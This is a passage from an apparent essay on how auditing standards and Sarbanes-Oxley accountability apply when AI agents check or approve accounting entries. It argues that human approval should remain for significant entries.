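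AS 2201 tells auditors to ask whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it properly. The question does not fit an agent well. An agent may be highly competent at comparing invoices, as recent accounting tests suggest, but it has authority only in the sense that someone has given it a permission. The company can present the agent as an automated control and name an employee responsible for it. It then has to show that the agent works reliably, which, for the reasons above, takes far more testing than it would for a fixed rule.

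People remain responsible for the accounts in any case. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its reports and accept responsibility for its internal controls. The Board similarly says that institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. A chief financial officer who lets one agent post entries prepared by another cannot shift responsibility for a misstatement to either agent.

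None of these texts prevents a firm from using an agent to find problems. The legal uncertainty begins when the agent's approval is the only one. A firm can avoid most of that uncertainty by letting the checking agent hold entries but not release them. A fixed rule may be enough to release a $40 software subscription charge that matches last month's bill, but an auditor will probably want to speak to the person who approved a $2 million adjustment to revenue made just before year-end.
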